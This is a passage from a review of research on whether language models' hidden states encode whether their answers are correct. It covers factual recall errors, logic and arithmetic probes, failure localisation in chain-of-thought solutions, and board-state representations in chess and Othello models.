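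They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name, so that information from it could not reach later tokens, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as recalled if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as detached from the question otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 recalled errors and 7,381 detached errors.

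They then trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUC for Llama, along with two measures that don't use hidden states.

| What the detector used | Correct answers against detached errors | Correct answers against recalled errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
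| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 on detached errors and 0.63 on recalled errors. Page views, which measure only how well known a person is, separated correct answers from detached errors almost as well as the hidden states did, so most of that separation seems to reflect familiarity.

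The recalled errors also bear on the compression explanation, because Llama assigned them about as much probability as correct answers, so they took about as few bits to encode. Krestnikov's coherent errors are similar in this respect. The recalled errors also show a limit of the circuit that Ravfogel and colleagues found, which compares a statement with a stored attribute. If a model has stored Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the circuit will detect no mismatch in the statement that he was born there.

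The high scores for detached errors result partly from how these errors are defined, since a probe needs only to detect that the model made little use of the name. Cheang and colleagues therefore also disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the last token. This affected recalled errors about as much as correct answers, and detached errors much less, which suggests that recalled errors and correct answers come from similar processes.

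The score of 0.69 is harder to interpret. It may be a faint signal of truth, since the answer's probability doesn't help separate correct answers from errors. But every recalled error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, and many correct answers fall below that average, so a probe could treat very strong dependence on the name as a sign of error. Matching each recalled error with a correct answer that depends equally on the name would remove this cue.

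Detectors may do worst on the topics people ask about most. On questions about the people with the fewest page views, Llama answered 5% correctly, and about 1% of its errors were recalled. On questions about the people with the most page views, it answered 52% correctly, and 29% of its errors were recalled. The type of error also affected training. After learning to refuse questions that had produced detached errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the equivalent training on recalled errors, it refused only 33%. These results come from four kinds of question about people, so recalled errors may be easier or harder to detect in other subjects.

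### Predicting one model's success from another model

A model might still have information about its own answers that other models lack. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by giving the same question to two models and using probes on each model's hidden states to predict whether one of them would answer correctly. For example, they predicted Qwen's success from Qwen's hidden states and from Llama's. If the two predictions are equally accurate, the probe on Qwen may be detecting only properties of the question. The study used three models with seven to nine billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. The probes used the hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer.

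On the full test sets, another model's hidden states generally predicted a model's success about as well as the model's own did. This was true for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three in mathematics. An embedding model, which represents text but doesn't answer questions, did nearly as well on the factual questions and equally well in mathematics.

But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical problems. A probe that perfectly detected whether Llama would succeed would therefore also correctly predict whether Qwen would succeed on about 80% of the factual questions, without any information about Qwen. To address this, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining them, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

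On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than another model's did for every combination of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small. When the test also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage for the three smaller models averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUC across layers and was not always statistically significant. It was close to zero in early layers and began to grow around layers 10 to 15, which fits a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a memory.

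The selection of questions makes the size of this advantage hard to interpret. Where the two models disagree, a perfect detector of Llama's success is wrong about Qwen every time, so information about the other model, which helped on the full test, now makes predictions worse. The comparison can show that hidden states contain information specific to each model, but it probably exaggerates how useful that information is on ordinary questions.

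In mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no advantage over other models' in predicting its success, even where the models disagreed. On one of the two datasets, other models' hidden states usually predicted it better. These results don't rule out that a model can detect its own mathematical mistakes, because the probes read the hidden state before the first token of a solution that could run to 2,048 tokens, when the model had not yet made any mistakes.

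Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and read the model's hidden states for the list. On the factual datasets, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. The lists didn't show what the question asked, so most of the information the probes used must have come from the topics and names. On harder mathematical problems, the probes kept 76% of their advantage, perhaps because a word such as "eigenvalue" indicates a difficult topic. On grade-school problems they fell to chance, as might be expected when the difficulty lies in the calculation and the nouns are everyday ones such as "savings account".

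### What the question alone gives away

Another way to test for information about the question is to predict success from the question's text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with four baselines that don't use hidden states. One uses the question's words, and another uses numerical features such as its length and any year it mentions. A third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds a label for the question's expected difficulty.

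Such baselines matter because many test sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training. A probe can then predict whether the model will answer correctly by detecting a recent year. Kazei's set of 784 questions adds obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known older questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the recent ones.

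On these questions, the probe predicted which answers were correct only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. On the obscure questions, which all have the same difficulty label, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences were within the noise. Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines, so the comparison slightly favours the probe.

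Results for other questions depended on the model. The table shows by how many percentage points the probe's accuracy exceeded the best baseline's when half the answers were correct.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Size can't explain Llama's lead, since the larger Qwen model has more parameters. Refusals explain little of it. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and these refusals counted as incorrect answers, but with refusals excluded its lead over the baseline was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. When Kazei fitted the Llama probe to one of the three question sets and tested it on another, it kept 81% of its average lead over always giving the more common label. In the same test, the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than that rule.

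Kazei suggests that Llama's signal comes from its later training. Meta had the Llama 3 models answer questions, identified the kinds they confidently got wrong, and trained them to refuse those. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If this is the cause, developers taught the model to distinguish questions it can answer from ones it can't, and the signal is not simply a by-product of learning to predict text. But the models also differ in other ways, so training one model with and without this stage would be a better test.

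Familiarity with names could explain part of Llama's lead. A classifier that uses only words has no information about how well known a person is if the name wasn't in its training examples, but the model's hidden state may reflect how often the name appeared in the model's training text. None of Kazei's baselines used page views, which worked so well for Cheang and colleagues. However, some names must also have appeared more often than others in the Qwen models' training text, so familiarity alone doesn't explain why the Qwen probes gained so little.

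Kazei found a clearer signal for whether a model was about to refuse or give a wrong answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 7.4 points more accurate than the best baseline. Nearly all of that model's refusals begin with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. The phrase starts with "As", and the probe's direction mostly raised the probability of that word. A strong push along the direction made all 30 tested wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% became refusals and the rest still gave an answer. A push the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all correct answers intact. The direction thus controls how the answer opens and has little effect on which facts the model can recall. Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect.

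### Comparing answers to the same question

A model can give several answers to one question, some right and some wrong. Comparing these answers removes the effects of the question's difficulty and its subject's familiarity. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Most of the questions were synthetic logic problems in which the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

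In an earlier test, Kirin read the hidden states just before the line with the final answer. On grade-school mathematics, the length features of a solution predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.687, not far below the 0.745 for the hidden states. The token limit affected the labels. In a rerun on other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, and 94.2% of those that gave a readable answer did with a limit of 448. Many solutions labeled wrong had run out of tokens, so a probe could succeed by detecting long ones. On one set of logic problems, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before the point where the probe read them, so the probe might have been judging a finished answer.

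Kirin then used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only answers that had not reached a conclusion by then. A probe on the hidden states predicted success with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. But the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt, which depend only on the question, gave an AUC of 0.686.

A second set of 1,164 harder questions tested the effect of difficulty more strictly. Token probabilities and six facts about each question together gave an AUC of 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 from hidden states alone. Adding the hidden states to the other predictors raised their AUC by 0.053 to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase was −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero. One of the six facts was which option was correct. This would be unknown for a new question, but including it was a fair control because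 the hidden states also contained it.

The probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't produce this result, because both answers in a pair were to the same question. However, a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right, so the information was also in the visible text.

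Both may have been detecting which answer came sooner. The wrong answer came sooner in 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. Kirin made this check after seeing the main result, so it needs repeating. The probe also did not clearly beat chance in two other tests, ranking 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics and 57% with another version of the model.

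The remaining signals in these studies mostly concern how a model produced an answer: whether it had stored the fact, whether its training had taught it to refuse, or whether it was rushing. For factual questions, this favours the data-regularities explanation, because what a model recalls depends on what its training text repeated. Reasoning about the facts could still contribute to Llama's stronger signal or to the 0.69 on recalled errors, but neither result requires it. A stricter test would compare a true and a false answer that the model had recalled for the same question, using false answers that occur with the subject more often than the true ones. The model would then be equally familiar with the subject in both cases, and frequency would favour the false answer, as it does when a model answers that Obama was born in Chicago.

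## Logic, arithmetic and board positions

A model can't recall the verdict on an argument, a sum or a chess game that it has never processed. Any correctness signal for such text must come from a calculation on the input or from a cue that happens to accompany correct answers. The logic and grid tasks of Villuri and colleagues help distinguish these two sources.

### Valid and invalid conclusions

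The logic task uses 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 arguments. Each argument appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil that differs by one change of meaning. Most foils add or remove a negation. Others swap two parts of the sentence. For example, a conclusion about an application that builds and a module that passed its tests becomes one about a module that builds and an application that passed its tests.

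Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered YES every time on this task. Villuri and colleagues fitted probes to the hidden states for 29 of the structures, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The AUC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on each structure, so the probe had not just learned the forms of particular proofs. They chose the layer using only the structures in the fitting data, so the score doesn't come from picking the best of many test results.

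They also made 503 foils with fixed rules. The AUC varied with the kind of change:

| Change to the conclusion | AUC |
|---|---|
| Negating the main clause | 0.994 |
| Adding or removing a negation elsewhere | 0.985 |
| Changing "some" to "all" | 0.975 |
| Swapping who does what to whom | 0.917 |
| Exchanging parts of two joined clauses | 0.864 |
| Replacing one entity with another | 0.76–0.81 |

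Most of the signal that built up in the middle layers also reached the model's output. The difference between the YES and NO scores separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.887, but the YES score was higher for every item. Subtracting one constant from this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. When the model could write out its reasoning first, it got 90% right, which suggests that the written steps added computation.

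In the version of the model trained only to predict text, the difference between the YES and NO scores already had an AUC of 0.91. Next-token prediction was evidently enough to produce the signal without later training to follow instructions, though this doesn't show whether the signal came from reasoning.

### Removing the premises

A valid conclusion may also be more believable than its foil, so a probe could succeed by detecting plausibility. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt. A probe on the resulting hidden states still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises present. Replacing the premises with those of another argument gave a score of 0.828. Neither altered prompt contained the premises that made the conclusion valid, so most of the valid conclusions must differ from their foils in some way other than validity.

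Negation is the main reason, because the original conclusions were sensible sentences and negating one often produces an odd sentence. On negated foils, the probe scored 0.933 without any premises. Since 88% of the foils in the main test added or removed a negation, the overall score of 0.964 is a poor measure of logical ability.

Role swaps are a much better test because both versions contain the same words and are grammatical. For example, if the premises establish that the auditor checks the supplier, the foil might say that the supplier checks the auditor. The probe's AUC on these foils was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. There were only 46 foils, so both numbers are uncertain, but the gap is far larger than sampling noise would explain. The signal on these foils must therefore depend on the relationship between the premises and the conclusion.

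### Validity and plausibility share a direction

Models also confuse validity with plausibility in their answers, as people do. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about categories such as dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were true in the real world. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly when it answered immediately.

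| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

On average, the model was 35 percentage points more accurate when plausibility pointed to the right answer. Reasoning step by step reduced this gap to about 10 points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed a validity direction and a plausibility direction from class means. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between the directions averaged roughly 0.5 to 0.64. The validity direction's similarity was almost zero with a direction for whether one category includes another, and slightly negative with a direction for harmlessness. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in certain late layers reversed many of the models' judgments of validity, and the validity direction had the same effect on judgments of plausibility. Models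 whose two directions were more similar tended to show more bias.

Some of this similarity could have come from the researchers grouping the examples by the models' own answers instead of the correct ones. Based on the accuracies in the table, about 70% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The class means would therefore differ in plausibility even if the model represented validity separately from plausibility. But this imbalance can't be the main cause, because it almost disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, while the directions remained just as similar.

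An effect of the answer words is harder to rule out. The shared direction may partly represent an approving answer, because "valid" and "true" both express approval and steering worked only in late layers, where the hidden state is close to producing a word. Asking the models to reply with arbitrary letters would help test this.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from training data, in which most valid arguments have true premises. Separating the two properties would therefore do little to improve a model's predictions during training. This is a version of the data-regularities explanation, and researchers could test it by training models on text in which validity and truth vary independently.

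### Following an ant across a grid

In the grid task of Villuri and colleagues, no answer is more plausible than another on its own, because each wrong position for the ant is the true endpoint of another path. Suppose three paths end at (−3, 2), (1, −1) and (2, 4). If each path is also paired with the next path's endpoint as a wrong answer, each position appears once as a true candidate and once as a false one. A classifier given only the candidate position can therefore do no better than guess.

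The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES to everything. The probes were tested on path lengths not used to fit them. Probe AUC fell from 0.704 on paths of two or three moves to 0.581 on paths of four to six, and the AUC for the difference between the YES and NO scores fell from 0.587 to 0.538.

We would expect this decline if the model computes the position, because each extra move is another chance to make a mistake. A model that updated the position correctly 80% of the time after each move would be right 64% of the time after two moves and 33% after five.

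The model may still not have tracked the ant. The digits of the true endpoint, (−3, 2), appear in the instructions to go three left and two up, while those of the foil, (1, −1), do not. A model could often pick the right answer by matching digits, which is also a computation on the input but a much simpler one than adding up the moves. Matching would work less well on longer paths, where opposite moves partly cancel. Foils that reuse the true endpoint's digits, such as (3, −2) and (−2, 3), would show how much of the 0.704 comes from matching.

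### Probing answers that models write themselves

In both tasks, the researchers supplied the candidate answer. When Villuri and colleagues had the models write their own conclusions, the apparent evidence for an internal representation of correctness largely disappeared. They compared probes trained on hidden states with a classifier that used ten visible features of each answer, including its length, format and completeness. For a four-billion-parameter model, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probes.

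Small models often fail this task by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, so many wrong answers are recognizable on sight. The probe may have detected this incompleteness. Even before the answer began, features of the problem's difficulty predicted correctness better than every probe did.

The results also depend on how answers are labelled. An automatic keyword check marked 15.7% of the answers correct, while two language models acting as strict judges accepted only 5.5%. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its length and wording, so a probe can predict keyword labels without detecting whether the conclusion follows. With these labels, the probe scored 0.856 and a predictor based on visible features scored 0.870. Both scores stayed high on new proof structures, so success on new problems does not rule out that a probe relies on surface cues.

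### Types of reasoning and types of dataset

The same kind of cue can make a model seem to use different internal processes for different types of reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, accuracy fell from perfect to chance once the researchers removed the effects of format by subtracting everything that the problem's source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict.

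This result shows that the perfect score was not evidence of separate reasoning processes, though the model may still have them. Each type of problem came from its own dataset, so the dataset label also identified the type of reasoning. Removing the dataset's effect gives all three groups essentially the same average hidden state, and a linear probe will then fail regardless of what the model represents. A fair test would need several types of reasoning from each dataset.

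*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared steps within solutions to mathematical problems, using GPT-5 to label each step as recall, deduction, arithmetic or one of five other operations. Qwen3-8B's hidden states distinguished the operations with an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the words in the step and 0.718 for its position in the solution. The hidden states therefore contained information beyond the wording, although the labels are imperfect, since GPT-5 matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 steps.

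That information is about the kind of step the model is writing, not whether the step is right. Jeong and colleagues tested the same probes on steps that contained an error, such as a wrong sum or a misused theorem. The AUC was 0.955 on these steps, compared with 0.971 on error-free steps of the same kinds from the same failed solutions. A hidden state can therefore represent arithmetic almost as clearly when the arithmetic is wrong as when it is right.

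### Computing a sum and checking one

A model can also compute the right sum without using it to check a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models short word problems with worked solutions. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13 and conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, the conclusion or both, and asked the models whether the solution was valid.

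A model counted as correct on a pair of solutions only if it accepted the right one and rejected the wrong one. Qwen2.5-1.5B did this for about 60% of pairs when the error appeared in one place, but for only 12% when the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16" followed by 16 apples. The other three models also had great difficulty with these consistent errors, although all four could complete the equation correctly every time.

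The cause was a set of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, in the lower and middle layers. These heads responded when the digits in the equation matched those in the conclusion. When Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the activity of six of them with activity from a solution whose numbers disagreed, the models became much better at rejecting the consistent errors. Replacing six randomly chosen heads did not have this effect. The models' judgments therefore depended largely on whether the two numbers agreed.

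A linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers, too late for this comparison to use it. The researchers copied a hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B into layer 1 to make information about the sum available earlier. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by around 81 points.

The models reach these verdicts by computing on the input, so the verdicts don't just reflect which equations are common. But the computation checks whether the numbers agree, so it misses consistent errors. A correctness probe tested only on mismatched numbers could therefore appear to detect false sums when it is detecting inconsistency. The models were small and most had little specialised training in mathematics, so larger ones may do better.

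### Reading the right digit before a wrong answer

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it answered. They trained some probes to predict the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and others to predict the correct hundreds digit. Both kinds reached over 90% accuracy in late layers.

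The researchers had selected the sums so that the model answered about half of them incorrectly. A probe that detected only the model's intended digit would therefore find the correct digit about half the time. The higher score suggests that the hidden state contained information about the right answer even when the model was about to write a wrong one. By comparing the two predicted digits, the researchers could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model would make an error.

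A probe that predicted the digit itself with a single weighted sum, on a scale from 0 to 9, did poorly. A probe that treated the digits as points on a circle, with 9 next to 0, did well, and so did one with a separate weighted sum for each digit. A linear probe can therefore give a negative result because it was designed for the wrong arrangement of the digits.

A flexible probe might do some of the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by probing layer 5, where small neural networks could read the digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding these digits, they should also have found the correct sum at that layer, but they found it only in much later layers. This is decent evidence that the model did most of the addition, but it isn't conclusive, because learning to add from a few hundred examples is harder for a probe than learning to read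 one digit. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum.

A detector could also predict errors from how close a sum is to a carry. In 452 + 349 = 801 and 452 + 346 = 798, the last two digits of each number add up to about 100 (101 and 98), so a small mistake there can change the hundreds digit. The detector could flag all such sums as risky without finding the right answer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes errors on close carries to a failure to anticipate how carries cascade, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) similarly assumes that most wrong digits come from wrong carries. Comparing sums that are equally close to a carry would remove this cue, which in any case would not explain how probes recover the correct digit.

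The detectors transferred to addition steps in word problems with about 85% accuracy and no further training, which suggests that the model represents sums similarly in both settings. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 12% of the errors, so it could rarely use this information to fix a mistake.

### Longer mathematical solutions

When a probe predicts failure in longer solutions, the signal it uses may not come from checking any of the steps. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-3B on solutions to competition-style problems. Hidden states after a full solution predicted whether it was correct with an AUC of 0.953. In a smaller test of 89 problems, the AUC was 0.787 after the first step and 0.800 after the whole solution. Because the signal was about as strong after the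 first step, it can't come mainly from checking the later ones.

The words of the first step gave an AUC of only 0.590, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model detects errors it doesn't express. Problem difficulty is at least as good an explanation for much of the signal. Difficulty is the same for every solution to a given problem, and the probe was much less useful for comparing such solutions. When it chose one of 12, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. With three solutions, it did no better than a random choice. It still gave wrong solutions higher error scores on average, so it probably also detected something about the particular solution.

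Predicting correctness from better features of the text can remove most of the probe's advantage. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested models with four and eight billion parameters on hard problems. Hidden states predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.81. Eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model checks or abandons earlier work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

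They also looked for where each failed solution became unrecoverable. They restarted the model from successive steps, sampled several continuations, and found the first step after which the estimated chance of a right answer never rose above 10%. A probe that checks the reasoning should respond at that step. No single probe they tested located that step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone.

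For the larger model, a probe trained on final correctness also classified 81% of failed solutions with such a step as correct, compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout, possibly because a solution committed to a wrong answer resembles a finished, correct one. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states gave the opposite ranking, so the ranking depends partly on the probe.

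Hidden states from a written solution can carry a usable result. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied single states from written solutions into runs where the model had to answer immediately. For a Llama model, 17% of the copied states led to the right answer, and linear probes separated these from the rest with an average AUC of 0.84 across 25 tasks. The researchers then built a direction for each question from its successful and unsuccessful states, which raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. They needed the correct answers to sort the states, so the method cannot solve new questions. Averaging the directions over a task left accuracy at 46%, so the useful information seems to be specific to each question rather than a general direction towards correct answers.

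### Board positions in models trained on games

Board games allow a stricter test because the rules fix the exact position after every move. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes it as a transformer with 25 million parameters whose predicted moves are legal more than 99% of the time, although it learned only from lists of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes recovered the whole board from its hidden states. When the researchers changed a piece on this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal for the edited position.

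Those probes were small neural networks, so they might have reconstructed the board themselves. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were enough if they classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by color. Changing the hidden states along these linear directions also changed the model's moves.

Karvonen (2024) extended this work to chess and, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026) notes, looked for representations of the board and the players' skill. The training games included about 16 million played by people on Lichess and 8 million played by the chess program Stockfish. Karvonen concluded that the models had learned to represent the state of the game. Memorised games could not cover the positions that arise in new ones, so these results are among the best evidence that next-token prediction can produce a representation computed from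 the input.

Later work found that such representations are less reliable than high rates of legal moves suggest. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had each play against opponents designed to provoke illegal moves. On each turn, the strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

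Models trained on the larger collections predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. Yet the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games. Against a model trained on the Lichess games, it succeeded in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. The Lichess model had evidently learned more about the positions people reach than about the rules that apply to all positions.

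Linear probes could recover the board from these models too, but the models often failed to act on it. Balogh and Jelasity tested an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. Of the illegal moves it provoked from the Lichess model, 81% were also illegal on the board that the probe recovered. The hidden state therefore contained the information needed to reject most of these moves. Training the model to predict the board alongside the next move barely changed how often opponents could provoke an illegal move.

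They conclude that the recovered board has little causal influence on the predicted move in most of their models. They probed only the last layer, which is a reason for caution. A model could use the board in its middle layers to work out the legal moves, and the last layer might retain a copy that no longer affects the move. The edits that changed Othello-GPT's moves were made at intermediate layers. Repeating such edits on the chess models would help settle the question.

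A representation of the board may also consist of many partial rules. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT that found many separate heuristics, similar to those *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found for sums. Such rules can work in nearly every ordinary game and still fail when an opponent searches for positions they don't cover.

### Why chess models learn what SONAR did not

The participant who probed SONAR could not recover board features, but SONAR's training did far less to encourage a representation of chess positions. The chess models trained on millions of complete games in one consistent notation, while SONAR trained mostly on short sentences and their translations. Any chess notation in SONAR's data was probably rare and incomplete.

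The training tasks also reward different things. There are 4,032 ways to choose a starting square and a different destination, so a model with no other information needs about 12 bits to encode a move. If 30 moves are legal and equally likely, a model that tracks the board needs only 4.9 bits, about 7 fewer. In random games, where strategy doesn't help, using the rules and the current position is almost the only way to achieve this reduction.

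SONAR's decoder could in principle make the same saving, since it also predicts one token at a time. But its encoder can pass on the moves themselves, which the decoder can copy without representing the board. The encoder also has to fit the whole game into one embedding, while a chess model keeps a hidden state for every token and can attend to each earlier move.

SONAR's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether compression can produce a representation of the board. A more informative experiment would train two models on the same chess games, one to predict the next move and one to rebuild the game from a fixed-size embedding. If only the next-move model represented the board, the difference would come from the training task or the single embedding, not the amount of chess in the training data.
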